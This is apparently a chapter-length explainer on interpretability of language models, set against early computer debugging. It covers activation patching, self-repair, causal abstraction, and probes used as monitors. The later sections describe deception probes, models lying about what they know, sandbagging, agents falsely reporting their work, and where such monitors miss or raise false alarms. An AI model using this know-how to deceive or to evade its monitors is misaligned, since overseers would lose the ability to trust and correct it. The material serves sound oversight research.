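They studied automata, which are simple machines with a fixed number of possible states. An automaton reads its input one symbol at a time, and each new state depends only on the old state and the next symbol:

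qₜ = δ(qₜ₋₁, σₜ)

Here q is the state, σ is the symbol, and δ is the rule for combining them. One of the simplest automata computes parity, which is whether a list of bits contains an odd or even number of 1s. Its state starts at 0, flips at each 1, and stays the same at each 0.

An ordinary program finds the parity of the eight bits 1 0 1 1 0 1 0 0 in eight steps, and a programmer who halts it after the fifth step finds a running parity of 1. A tree needs three levels. The first level finds the parity of bits 1–2, 3–4, 5–6 and 7–8, the second combines these into the parity of bits 1–4 and 5–8, and the third combines those into the final answer, 0. The running parity after bit five never appears, because no value in the tree covers exactly the first five bits.

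Liu and colleagues required their transformers to give the state after every bit, which a single tree does not do. A transformer can manage this by running many overlapping trees at once, one for each position:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Running parity in a program | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Transformer, first round (last 2 bits) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
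| Transformer, second round (last 4 bits) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Transformer, third round (last 8 bits) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In this version, the running parity after bit five appears only in the third round, along with those for bits six, seven and eight. After the second round, position five holds a 0, the parity of bits two to five. A researcher comparing the network with the program's values would expect a 1 there and wrongly report a fault.

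The same trick works for any automaton. Each symbol acts as a function that turns one state into another, and applying four functions in turn gives the same result as first combining them in pairs. The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the input's length, so ten rounds are enough for about 1,000 symbols. Liu and colleagues call any solution with far fewer layers than symbols a shortcut.

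Parity has an even shorter solution, in which a single layer uses attention to count the 1s and the feed-forward block to turn the count into odd or even. The intermediate value is the count, here 4, which appears in neither the program nor the tree. Liu and colleagues proved that for some automata, such as one that tracks every possible rearrangement of five objects, no fixed number of layers can handle inputs of every length. The proof assumes that two classes of circuits, TC⁰ and NC¹, differ, as researchers conjecture.

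A proof that a shortcut exists doesn't mean that training will find it. Liu and colleagues trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using inputs of 100 symbols. For each automaton, the best of 20 attempts exceeded 99% accuracy. Training used at most a million of the more than 10³⁰ possible sequences, so the networks could not have memorized the answers. But *Simulating Weighted Automata over Sequences and Trees with Transformers* (2024), which extends the theory to automata that compute with numbers, reports that training reached the target accuracy on just over half of the automata, and that the number of layers needed didn't always match the theory.

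The shortcuts were also brittle. Networks that had learned parity from inputs with about half 1s became less accurate when the share of 1s changed or the inputs were longer. A network that counts the 1s would fail this way on counts that were rare or absent in training. Recurrent networks, an older type that updates its state once per symbol, stayed at 100% accuracy. Liu and colleagues did not claim that their transformers used the exact methods in the proofs, and could interpret only a few simple ones.

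### Which method trained models use

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, tested what trained models do on a task like following cups in a shell game. The model reads up to 100 rearrangements of three or five objects and has to give the order of the objects after each one. Li and colleagues first worked out what several possible algorithms would look like inside a model, so they could compare each prediction with what the same trained model did.

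If a model followed the rearrangements one at a time, each layer would add one correct state, and a probe on layer five could read about 5 of the 100 states. If the model combined them in pairs, the number of correct states would double at each layer, and the probe could read about 32. If the model worked out everything in parallel, all the states would become readable at some fixed layer, however long the input.

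In the trained models, the probes' accuracy rose roughly exponentially with depth, which fits pairing. Li and colleagues then changed the first rearrangement and copied activations from the original run into the altered one to see which positions still mattered at each layer. These results also fit pairing, and the researchers found no evidence that any model followed the rearrangements one at a time.

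Some models first computed whether the rearrangements so far amounted to an odd or even number of swaps. With three objects, this rules out three of the six possible orders. The models then used something like pairing to choose among the other three. They tended to do worse on long sequences than models that used pairing alone.

Two training runs that differed only in the order of the examples could produce different methods. GPT-2 models were split about evenly. Pythia models, the other family tested, mostly learned pairing if they had already trained on ordinary text, and the combined method if they had started from random weights. A researcher's chart of one model may therefore be wrong for another with the same design and training data.

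These models can still be followed layer by layer if we know what the values at each layer represent. The value at a middle layer might be the net effect of rearrangements five to eight, which is definite even though it isn't the order of the objects at any moment. Li and colleagues caution that matching the pattern an algorithm would produce doesn't prove that a model uses that algorithm. Their models were small and trained only for this task. It is an open question whether a large model uses anything similar to track the people and objects in a story.

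### The dispute over a full account

Li and colleagues had only a few candidate algorithms to compare. Nobody has a list of candidates for most of what a large model does, and researchers disagree about whether such a model's mechanisms can be fully explained.

Hendrycks and Hiscott argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that a model's computation probably can't be reduced to an explanation a person could understand. They compare models to the weather, which meteorologists predict without following every molecule. A leading model's weights fill terabytes, and a person can take in perhaps a paragraph. If a paragraph could capture what the weights do, they reason, a much simpler model would have been enough. A summary could describe the general pattern but would leave out the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

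This is a strong argument against explaining a whole model with a short account. An account of one answer can be much shorter, as the Dallas graph shows, because most of the model's knowledge has no bearing on the capital of Texas. But even an account of one answer may miss unusual cases. The account of 36 + 59 fits the normal run well but does not explain why the altered run gave 91.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also list earlier disappointments in the field. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly influenced a decision, barely changed when researchers replaced some of a model's layers with random values. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one type of sentence until researchers tried a different collection of text. In 2023, a DeepMind team spent months tracing how the 70-billion-weight model Chinchilla did one task, and its explanation held up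 less well when the task's format changed slightly. The list omits attribution graphs, which had appeared seven weeks before the essay. These graphs partly address the complaint about effort, since Lindsey and colleagues report that the overall picture in a successful graph is usually clear within one or two hours. Checking that picture takes longer, and the estimate excludes time spent training the transcoder and working on prompts where the method fails.

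Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather study patterns of activity across many neurons and adjust them directly, without working out the mechanism. They note that models often keep most of their behavior when researchers remove entire layers. Each instruction in the 650's program clearly had a function. Without the subtraction, for example, the program would have given a wrong answer. A layer is harder to describe as a step when the model keeps most of its behavior without it.

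Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for continuing interpretability research in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, written in April 2025. He called it "basically unacceptable" for people to be totally ignorant of how very powerful systems work. He expected something like an MRI scan for AI within five to ten years, and set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most problems in models by 2027. He cited the Dallas circuit as evidence of progress. He also described an exercise much like Andree's bug cards, in which one team planted a flaw in a model and several other teams found it, some using interpretability tools. He acknowledged that researchers had found only a small number of circuits, by hand, and he expected a model to contain millions.

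The two sides are partly arguing about different goals. A scan that finds most problems doesn't have to explain every mechanism. Hendrycks and Hiscott make this point themselves when they note that a real MRI shows which regions of a brain are active but can't follow a thought from neuron to neuron.

Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team and helped to develop transcoders, has settled on more limited aims. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that the idea of fully understanding a model "hasn't really panned out" and that he saw no realistic way to get the robust guarantees some people want. He thought the field had already produced useful results for safety and could produce more. He said he had become "a big convert to probes", and he favors combining several methods that each add some confidence. His essay *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive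 AI* criticizes the hope that interpretability will provide highly reliable safeguards, a hope he says he once shared.

Events since then have mostly supported Nanda's position. In December 2026, a year after Nanda's team explained its move away from reverse-engineering whole models, Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar shift. In announcing it, Lindsey acknowledged that a complete explanation had proven difficult. The graphs of 2026 still cover short prompts and depend on an imperfect copy of the model. Partial accounts are useful when researchers find something with them, as they did with the swap from Texas to California, but finding nothing is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong. Lindsey and colleagues wrote that if they searched a model for dangerous reasoning with their methods and found none, this should reduce suspicion only very modestly, because there would be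 a significant chance that they had missed it.

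## What happens when a value is changed and the run continues?

An operator at the IBM 650's console could key a new number into a location on the drum, press start and see how the answer changed. Suppose the operator changes C, in location 0053, from 133 to 1133. In the correct program from the planning chart, the subtraction then leaves 9000 instead of 10000. After multiplying by 20 and dividing by 200, the machine punches 900 instead of 1000. The faulty version, which subtracts B instead of C, still punches 29, so its answer does not depend on C.

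To test whether a model uses the information a probe has found, a researcher can try the same kind of change, but has no chart showing which of several thousand numbers to change or what to put there. Researchers usually copy the new values from another run of the same model, a method called activation patching. Lindsey and colleagues used a form of it when they replaced Texas with California.

### Three runs and a score

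Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, divide the method into three runs:

1. In the clean run, the researcher gives the model "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves its activations. The model favors "Paris".
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher changes the landmark, so the prompt is "The Colosseum is in", and records the output. The model favors "Rome".
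3. In the patched run, the researcher gives the model the Colosseum prompt again. When the program reaches a chosen part, such as one attention head, a hook replaces that part's output with the one saved from the clean run. The program computes everything after that point from the new value.

The output score is the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome". The normalized effect of the patch is

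(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the score is 3 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 1 in the patched run. The effect is (1 + 2) / (3 + 2) = 0.6, so copying one activation moved the score 60% of the way back to its clean value. An effect of 0 means the patch left the corrupted score unchanged, and 1 means it fully restored the clean score. The researcher repeats the patched run for every other part of interest. Patching each attention head in Llama 3.1 405B separately would take 16,128 runs, so researchers often start with larger parts or use faster approximations.

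Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) warn in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that a patch may raise the score by damaging the model. If the damage left the model with no preference between the two cities, the patched score would be 0 and the formula would give 0.4, even though the patch had restored nothing about the Eiffel Tower. Looking at the two logits separately helps to catch this. Measuring the probability of "Paris" instead causes another problem, because the same rise of 2 in a logit can add 1 percentage point or 40, depending on the starting probability.

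The choice of prompts matters too, since patching detects only what differs between the runs. Pairing "The Colosseum is in" with "The Louvre is in" locates activations that depend on the landmark, while pairing "The Colosseum is in" with the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" locates those that depend on the language. Neither pair would reveal a part of the model that responds only to whether the sentence is about a place.

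Some researchers corrupt a prompt by adding random noise to the numbers for its key tokens. Zhang and Nanda used factual prompts and GPT-2 XL to compare this with replacing the words with others. When they patched groups of five feed-forward blocks, noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, but replacing words did not. They suspect that noise puts the model into states it never reaches on real text, and they recommend replacing words instead.

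### Restoring an answer and breaking it

Researchers can also copy an activation the other way, from the corrupted run into the clean one, to test whether the model needs that part to give the right answer. Copying from the clean run into the corrupted one tests whether the part is enough to restore the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda explain why the two tests can give different results, using a simple circuit in which two parts feed a third that produces the answer. The table shows what happens when a researcher patches only one of the first two parts.

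| How the circuit works | Clean value copied into corrupted run | Corrupted value copied into clean run |
|---|---|---|
| The answer needs both parts | No effect | Breaks the answer |
| Either part is enough | Restores the answer | No effect |

In real models, some attention heads depend on earlier ones and others act as backups, so a researcher who patches in only one direction can miss parts that matter.

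Ablation is another way to test whether a model needs a part. It replaces the part's output with zeros, an average, or values from unrelated text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends ablation to test whether a part is necessary and patching to test whether it is sufficient.

### Debuggers for language models

Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) presented *LM-Debugger*, an interactive tool for inspecting and changing GPT-2 models. For each layer, it listed the most likely next tokens before and after the feed-forward block, and the ten largest contributions to the block's output. Each contribution was one neuron's activation multiplied by a fixed list of weights. The tool labelled each contribution by layer and number, such as L17D4005, and users could add their own names. They could also search for contributions that promoted particular words, and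 turn any contribution on or off for the rest of the run.

Given "My wife is working as a", GPT-2 predicted nurse, teacher or waitress. Geva and colleagues searched for contributions related to software engineering and turned on two of them, or 0.002% of the total. The top predictions became software, programmer, consultant and developer. According to InfoQ's *Allen Institute for AI Open-Sources AI Model Inspection Tool LM-Debugger*, the team also halved the toxicity of GPT-2's output by changing only ten contributions. These results show that a user could control the model this way, but they reveal less about why it originally predicted "nurse", partly because the tool did not show what the attention blocks were doing.

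OpenAI's Transformer Debugger (2024) was also for small models, but it covered attention heads and autoencoder features as well as neurons. A user could ask why the model had produced one token instead of another, or why a head had attended to a particular token. The tool found the parts that contributed, showed automatically generated explanations of them and traced how they were connected. The user could then change a part during the forward pass and see the effect, all without writing code. *LM Transparency Tool* (2024) describes another interactive tool, which highlights the parts relevant to a prediction so that the user has fewer to inspect.

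In 2026, researchers can browse attribution graphs on Neuronpedia, but they generally write patching experiments in code, using hooks or a library such as TransformerLens. Pyvene also lets researchers train an intervention instead of choosing it by hand, as Ferrando and colleagues note. *Weight Patching* (2026) still treats the clean and corrupted runs as the standard template, but describes them as less suitable for studying broad abilities such as following instructions, because a different instruction may change the whole task.

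### Later layers compensate

If a programmer removed an instruction on the 650, no other instruction took over its work. Language models are less predictable. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues studied a model with 7 billion weights on 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They replaced one layer's attention output with that layer's attention output from other prompts, then measured how much each later layer contributed to the logit of the token the model had originally favored.

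In one example, disabling the attention block in layer 18 made the one in layer 20 contribute more. Some late feed-forward blocks, which normally lower the favored token's logit, also lowered it less. When the disabled block was in a middle layer, these two responses together made up for about 70% of the drop in the logit.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) tested individual attention heads on ordinary text in several families of models. If a head adds 0.5 directly to the correct token's logit, but removing the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up the other 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found this kind of repair for many heads in later layers. The amount varied widely from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

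Possibly 30% of the repair came from the rescaling just before the model computes its logits, and that share didn't require any other part to take over the head's work. Removing a head often shrinks the residual stream, so the rescaling enlarges what remains. Enlarging it by 2% would raise a logit of 15 by 0.3, which is enough to account for all the repair in the example above.

Because of self-repair, a small effect from removing a part is weak evidence that the part is unimportant. McGrath and colleagues think more important parts may be more likely to have this protection. But repair is usually incomplete, so removing an important part tends to have some visible effect.

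Layers also counteract each other when nobody has interfered with the model. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what neighboring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven families of open-weight models, a layer's addition tended to point partly opposite to the previous layer's. To test whether the second layer was responding to the first, the researchers changed the size of the first layer's addition. The next layer opposed it more strongly when they doubled it, and sometimes added something similar itself when they removed it, especially early in the model.

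An operator who keyed a number into the 650 could rely on the next instruction to use it unchanged. In many language models, the next layer may partly cancel a change to a value. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that this could explain why other researchers had to raise some features to as much as ten times their highest normal strength to steer a model.

### Finding a place and editing it

A programmer who traced the 650's wrong answer to location 0103 could fix the program by correcting the instruction there. Researchers hoped to edit facts in a language model in a similar way. Earlier patching experiments had suggested that models store facts in the feed-forward blocks of their middle layers, so those blocks seemed the natural place to change the weights.

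Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found that they could change a fact by editing weights in places other than where patching had located it. The patching results did not predict which feed-forward block would be best to edit. Hase and colleagues also tried other kinds of edit, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. For one kind, success was related to the patching results, but the choice of layer predicted it far better.

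This may be because a patch changes an activation in one run, while an edit changes the weights for every run. *Weight Patching* describes activation patching as a way to find where a signal takes effect, including places that only pass it on or combine it with others. Restoring the signal there can bring back the right answer even if the model stores the fact elsewhere.

### A patch that works for the wrong reason

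A researcher who thinks a model represents a property along one direction in its activations can patch only that direction. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2023) showed that such a patch can change the output even if the model does not normally use the direction.

An activation with two numbers can show how this happens. It is (1, 0) in the clean run and (−1, 0) in the corrupted run. Later layers don't use the first number. They would produce the clean answer if the second number were 1, but it is 0 in both runs. The difference between the model's two answers must therefore come from somewhere other than this activation.

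Now the researcher patches along the diagonal, where both numbers rise together. Moving the corrupted activation to the clean activation's position on the diagonal adds 1 to each number, giving (0, 1). Later layers respond to the second number, and the model gives the clean answer. The patch has used the first number, which the model ignores, to set the second, which is otherwise always 0 in these runs. The researcher might wrongly conclude that the diagonal represents the property. Copying the whole activation would have exposed the mistake, because it gives (1, 0), which doesn't change the answer.

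Wu, Geiger and colleagues objected in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) that this definition of an illusion also covers intuitive explanations researchers would want to keep. A model's genuine representation of a property may include some directions that later layers ignore, so a patch that uses such a direction is not necessarily wrong. They attributed the illusions in Makelov and colleagues' real experiments to how the patches were trained and evaluated. The risk in the two-number example remains, but the reply makes it harder to decide which real results are examples of that risk.

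### Testing for a whole algorithm

One successful patch shows only that one change had the expected effect. Causal abstraction, a formal test of whether a network implements a given algorithm, requires that changing one of the algorithm's variables always produce the same output as making the matching change inside the network.

The school method of adding two-digit numbers has a variable for the carry. For 27 + 64, the carry is 1 and the answer is 91. For 18 + 11, the carry is 0. Using that 0 as the carry in 27 + 64 gives 81. To test a network, a researcher runs it on both sums and copies whatever represents the carry from the second run into the first. If the network uses the school method, it should answer 81. The researcher repeats this for many pairs of sums and counts how often the network's answer matches the one the method gives with the swapped carry.

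This requires a mapping that identifies which part of the activation represents the carry. The simplest kind assigns the carry to particular neurons, but models often spread information over many neurons. Distributed alignment search therefore rotates the activation space so that the researcher can patch along new directions instead of individual neurons. Training adjusts the rotation to make the patched network agree with the algorithm as often as possible. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), a study of Llama, describes the result as a small subspace that represents one of the algorithm's variables.

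### Matching any network to any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that the test becomes meaningless if there is no limit on how complicated the mapping can be, because any network that solves a task then matches any algorithm for that task. The proof assumes that the possible inputs can be listed, that every layer keeps enough information to tell them apart, and that some activation at each layer can produce each output. The network must also have room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.

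The match is possible even if the network never calculates the carry, because the mapping can calculate it from an activation that identifies the two numbers being added. Once the researcher has swapped in a different carry, the mapping can convert the result into whichever activation makes the network give the required answer.

Sutter and colleagues tested this on sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other. If Kristi is giving something to Juana, for example, the model should predict "Juana" next. Their algorithm had a variable for the order of the names. With a flexible enough mapping, language models with random weights, which cannot do the task, matched the algorithm 100% of the time. When the researchers allowed only rotations, the match was nearly perfect only in a fully trained model.

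Philosophers have long debated similar problems, such as whether a rock implements every simple automaton if we can match the rock's states to the automaton's however we like. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) connects the two debates and accepts Sutter and colleagues' theorem. It argues that researchers can use even a complicated mapping to control the network, so the network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense. But a good explanation should also predict what the network will do with new inputs. For example, if an algorithm explains how a model checks whether a price in Canadian dollars lies between two numbers, it should also work for prices in Turkish lira.

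Sutter and colleagues' own results support this requirement. When they tested a mapping on names not in its training examples, it no longer worked well.

Researchers can also choose the mapping before the test instead of training it. When *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) simplifies a network, it keeps some of the original activations and matches each one to itself. This avoids the objection, but it works only if the researcher already knows which activations to compare.

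More commonly, researchers allow only rotations or other linear mappings. They then need some reason to think that the model represents the variable linearly, and false matches are still possible. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with the carried 1 in Llama 3.1 8B, using mappings only slightly more flexible than rotations. At layer 20, a two-dimensional subspace appeared to represent the carry, and patching it changed the model's answers by ten, as a change in the carry should.

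A map of the subspace showed that one direction separated sums with a carry from sums without one, and a perpendicular direction raised or lowered the answer. The trained mapping had linked these two directions, much as the diagonal linked the two numbers in the earlier example. The researchers could also link the first direction to changes in the answer other than ten, which a carry would never cause. In another model, they linked the gender of a sentence's subject to whether the verb was singular or plural, although English has no such rule.

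Sutter and colleagues removed the subspace to check whether Llama needed it for addition. The model's accuracy fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random subspaces of the same size left it at about 99.1% on average. This suggests that the model adds without using the supposed carry. They treat the result as strong evidence, not proof, because other parts of the model may have compensated for the loss.

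## Can a run be stopped when a particular meaning appears?

An address stop on the IBM 650 could halt the machine when it reached location 0104, but not when the accumulator reached 291. Digital Equipment Corporation's *DDT-6 Dynamic Debugging Technique* (1965) describes a debugger for the PDP-6 computer that could combine the two kinds of condition. It held up to eight breakpoints, and the user could attach a test to each. In one of the manual's examples, the debugger checks whether accumulator 1 holds 100 each time the program reaches a breakpoint at address 6700. If it does, the program stops and the debugger prints the address and the accumulator's contents. Otherwise the program normally continues.

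This debugger made the test only at the chosen address. Halbert's 1978 LISP debugger could also check for a condition continuously while a program ran.

Every pass through a neural network reaches every layer, so the condition for stopping matters much more than the place, and a useful condition has to depend on the activations. A company might want to halt a model when it is about to lie, or when a user asks it for help with a cyberattack. No register records whether the model is lying, so nobody can test for it by comparing a register's value with a number such as 100. The usual substitute is a probe trained to recognize the property.

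### From token scores to an alarm

A probe gives every token a score. To get one decision for a whole text, a program combines the scores into a single number and compares it with a threshold. If the number is above the threshold, the program can halt the model, write a log entry or send the conversation to a reviewer.

The way the program combines the scores can decide the outcome. Suppose two prompts have 1,000 tokens each, harmless tokens usually score −1, and the threshold is 0. One prompt contains a harmful request of ten tokens that score 5 each. The other is harmless, but one of its words scores 6.

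| Method of combining scores | Prompt with harmful request | Harmless prompt with one high score |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all tokens | −0.94 | −0.99 |
| Highest single token | 5 | 6 |
| Highest value of a moving average that gives the newest token half the weight | 4.99 | 2.5 |
| Highest average of ten consecutive tokens | 5 | −0.3 |

Only the last method gets both prompts right. The overall average misses the request because 990 harmless tokens outweigh it, and the other two methods raise a false alarm over one word. The overall average also works poorly for halting a model mid-answer, because the program can't calculate it until the answer is finished.

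Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, met the same problem at Google DeepMind. They trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to recognize requests for help with cyberattacks. The training prompts were short, but some test prompts buried the request in large amounts of code. A probe that averaged over all tokens missed 99% of these long attacks. One that used the moving average missed only 2% but raised false alarms on 14% of ordinary long prompts. The researchers selected a probe that takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest. It missed 3% of the long attacks and raised false alarms on 1.2% of the ordinary long prompts.

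Another design, which learns how much weight to give each token, missed 88% of the long attacks. Training it on long prompts reduced the miss rate to 1.3%, but training then took 22 times as much compute.

Even the selected probe did much worse on some kinds of text than on others. It missed 9% of short attacks and 26% of those that developed over several turns. Its false-alarm rate was 0.7% on ordinary short prompts but 7% on harmless questions about cybersecurity. Google has used these findings to put probes into the public versions of Gemini. Kramár and colleagues tested only what users wrote, so their figures do not show how well a probe could halt Gemini partway through an answer.

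### What the probe responds to

The PDP-6 tested an exact condition, whether accumulator 1 held 100, and the programmer could see this by reading the instruction. But a researcher can't tell from a probe's weights whether it tests for the property its designers had in mind.

Probes for deception illustrate the difficulty. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained one on simple factual statements, such as one about the size of the blue whale. Each statement appeared once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to deceive, and the probe learned to tell which instruction the model had received. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports that this probe scored above 0.96 on tests that included concealed insider trading and deliberate underperformance. The score is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive response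 ranks above a randomly chosen honest one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. But the probe sometimes flagged completely honest responses.

Natarajan and colleagues tested a probe of this design on ten sets of deceptive and honest responses. It averaged 0.689, and on one set it scored 0.374, worse than guessing. Probes trained and tested on the same set scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so deception was detectable within those sets, but the signal differed from one kind of deception to another. Picking the best of 16 specialized probes for each set raised the average to 0.797, but the researchers picked them after seeing the results.

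The general probe also flagged harmless fiction. In another case, the model had instructions to protect Boeing's reputation, and a customer asked whether the company had known about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes. The model answered truthfully, but the probe flagged the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may flag honest answers as deceptive when the model's role calls for a lie.

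A lie and an honest answer can consist of the same words. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) studied cases in which a model says it doesn't know the answer to a dangerous question, which is a lie only if the model knows the answer. One of their detectors, built from role-play about denying knowledge, flagged nearly every reply that said "I do not know", whether true or false. They built another from questions the model could answer and questions nobody could, each followed by the same denial, so that the detector could not rely on the wording. It separated lies from identical honest denials on two of four models, and narrowly on a third.

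Single words can also mislead a probe. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to recognize conversations that could lead to serious harm. It fired when someone asked whether it was wrong to go through the emergency exit doors to collect a food delivery, but stopped firing when the researchers removed the word "emergency".

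Probes for harmful requests may detect the model's tendency to refuse rather than the harm itself. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) tested 15 models. At the same false-alarm rate, probes that read the activations just before the reply caught 44% of harmful prompts, while the models refused 32%. But the extra detections tracked the models' tendency to refuse, so such a probe would be of little help when a model has no tendency to refuse. Probes that read the end of the user's request depended less on the refusal decision, but were less accurate on reworded prompts.

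Rounding differences between runs matter much less. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that changing the batch size or numerical precision reversed fewer than one verdict in a thousand when the probe ran on the prompt. When it ran during generation, nearly all the changed verdicts occurred where rounding had changed the tokens the model produced.

### Choosing a threshold

A probe with a high AUROC can still be a poor alarm, because the AUROC covers every threshold and the operator must choose one. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to detect false claims by AI agents about work they had done. Its AUROC was 0.979. With the threshold set to allow false alarms on 5% of harmless turns, it caught all 37 cases. At 2% it caught 21, and at 1% only 7. The test was small, and the researchers obtained the activations by running the agents' transcripts through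 a different model.

Other studies also found low detection rates at a 1% false-alarm rate. McKenzie and colleagues' probe had an average AUROC above 0.91 on data unlike its training set, but caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations at that false-alarm rate. The best language model they tried as a monitor caught 55%. Al Zami and colleagues compared six detectors at the same false-alarm rate, and none caught more than 47% of the lies on any model.

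The false-alarm rate can also change after the operator has set the threshold. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) set thresholds meant to give at most 10% false alarms for an AI agent, but got 18.7–20% on new cases. The rate also depends on the type of text. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), probes for harmful requests flagged 0–3% of ordinary instructions but 29–42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

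Repeated checks make a false alarm more likely. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten checks is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. An operator who wants to check an agent at every turn therefore needs a much lower false-alarm rate per check.

Confirming a lower false-alarm rate takes more data. If an operator sets the threshold at the highest score in a sample of harmless cases, Gao explains, the sample must include at least 59 independent cases for the operator to be 95% confident that no more than 5% of similar cases will exceed it, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. By the same formula, confirming a rate of no more than 0.1% takes 2,995 cases.

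### A hundred cases in a million

Even a 1% false-alarm rate is high when the target is rare. Suppose a model writes a million responses and 100 of them are deceptive. A probe that catches 95% of the deceptive responses finds 95. If it also fires on 1% of the other 999,900, it raises 9,999 false alarms, so fewer than one in a hundred of its alarms is correct.

This problem is easy to miss in a test with equal numbers of high-stakes and ordinary conversations, like the one McKenzie and colleagues used. With 100 of each, their probe's rates would give 43 correct alarms and one false alarm. The same rates applied to the million responses still give 43 correct alarms, but with 9,999 false ones.

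How much this matters depends on what the alarm does. If it halts the model, 9,999 harmless answers are cut short. If it sends each flagged answer to a person for a five-minute review, the reviews take about 841 hours. If it only writes a log entry, that takes very little work, but someone still has to find the 95 real cases among the entries. On the PDP-6, a programmer who reached an unhelpful stop could type the command to proceed.

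One remedy is to send every alarm to a slower, more accurate check, such as a language model that reads the whole conversation. Suppose this second check confirms 80% of the real cases it receives. The table shows how the result changes with how often the second check also confirms the probe's false alarms.

| Method | Real cases found, out of 100 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
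|---|---|---|---|
| Probe alone, 1% false alarms | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Probe alone, 0.1% false alarms and the same detection rate | 95 | 1,000 | 9% |
| Probe, then a second check that repeats 1% of its false alarms | 76 | 100 | 43% |
| Probe, then a second check that repeats 10% of its false alarms | 76 | 1,000 | 7% |

In the best of these cases, human reviewers would have 176 alarms to read instead of 10,094, and the 176 would take them about 15 hours. But the second check misses 19 real cases and cannot recover the five that the probe missed. It also helps much less if it and the probe make mistakes on the same texts. The figures in the second row are optimistic, because raising the threshold to reduce false alarms usually means missing more real cases.

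Google DeepMind's version uses two thresholds. The program accepts a prompt if the probe's score is below the lower threshold, flags it if the score is above the upper one, and sends anything in between to a language model. This lets the language model catch some harmful prompts that a single threshold would miss. When the language model checked about 8% of the prompts, Kramár and colleagues measured a lower error rate for the combination than for either the probe or the language model alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide.

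McKenzie and colleagues likewise sent the cases their probe was least sure about to a language model. Having one small model check 40% of the cases worked as well as having it check all of them. They concluded that their probe was too weak to act directly on users but could be a first filter that takes little compute. Anthropic's interpretability team is similarly cautious about its own monitors.

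## Does written reasoning give a trace that can be stepped through?

Many language models now write out a chain of thought, working through the problem in words before they answer. A model produces this text one token at a time, as it produces any other text, and nothing in the process forces the words to match the computation behind them. A chain of thought is a series of steps, like the traces that EDSAC's checking routines printed, and it is easier to read than their lists of operation letters. But the EDSAC routines carried out the instructions they printed, so the printout had to match what the machine had done.

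### What passes from one token to the next

At the end of each forward pass, the program picks one token and discards the probabilities of all the others. In Llama 3.1 405B, the residual stream behind that choice holds 16,384 numbers, or about 262,000 bits, while a choice among 128,000 possible tokens carries about 17 bits. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) explains that if the numbers represented several plausible next steps, the text keeps only the one the program picked.

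Later passes can recover some of the rest from the KV cache, but the cache carries information only towards higher layers. Layer 101 computes its keys and values from the output of layer 100, and only layer 101 reads them at later positions. The first 100 layers of any later pass therefore can't use a result that first appeared after layer 100, unless that result affected the choice of token.

Only the chosen token goes back to the first layer. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that any long enough series of dependent steps has to pass through the text, which the model uses as working memory. Suppose a problem takes 300 steps, each of which depends on the result of the one before and takes at least one layer to compute. Llama has 126 layers, so it would have to write at least two tokens along the way.

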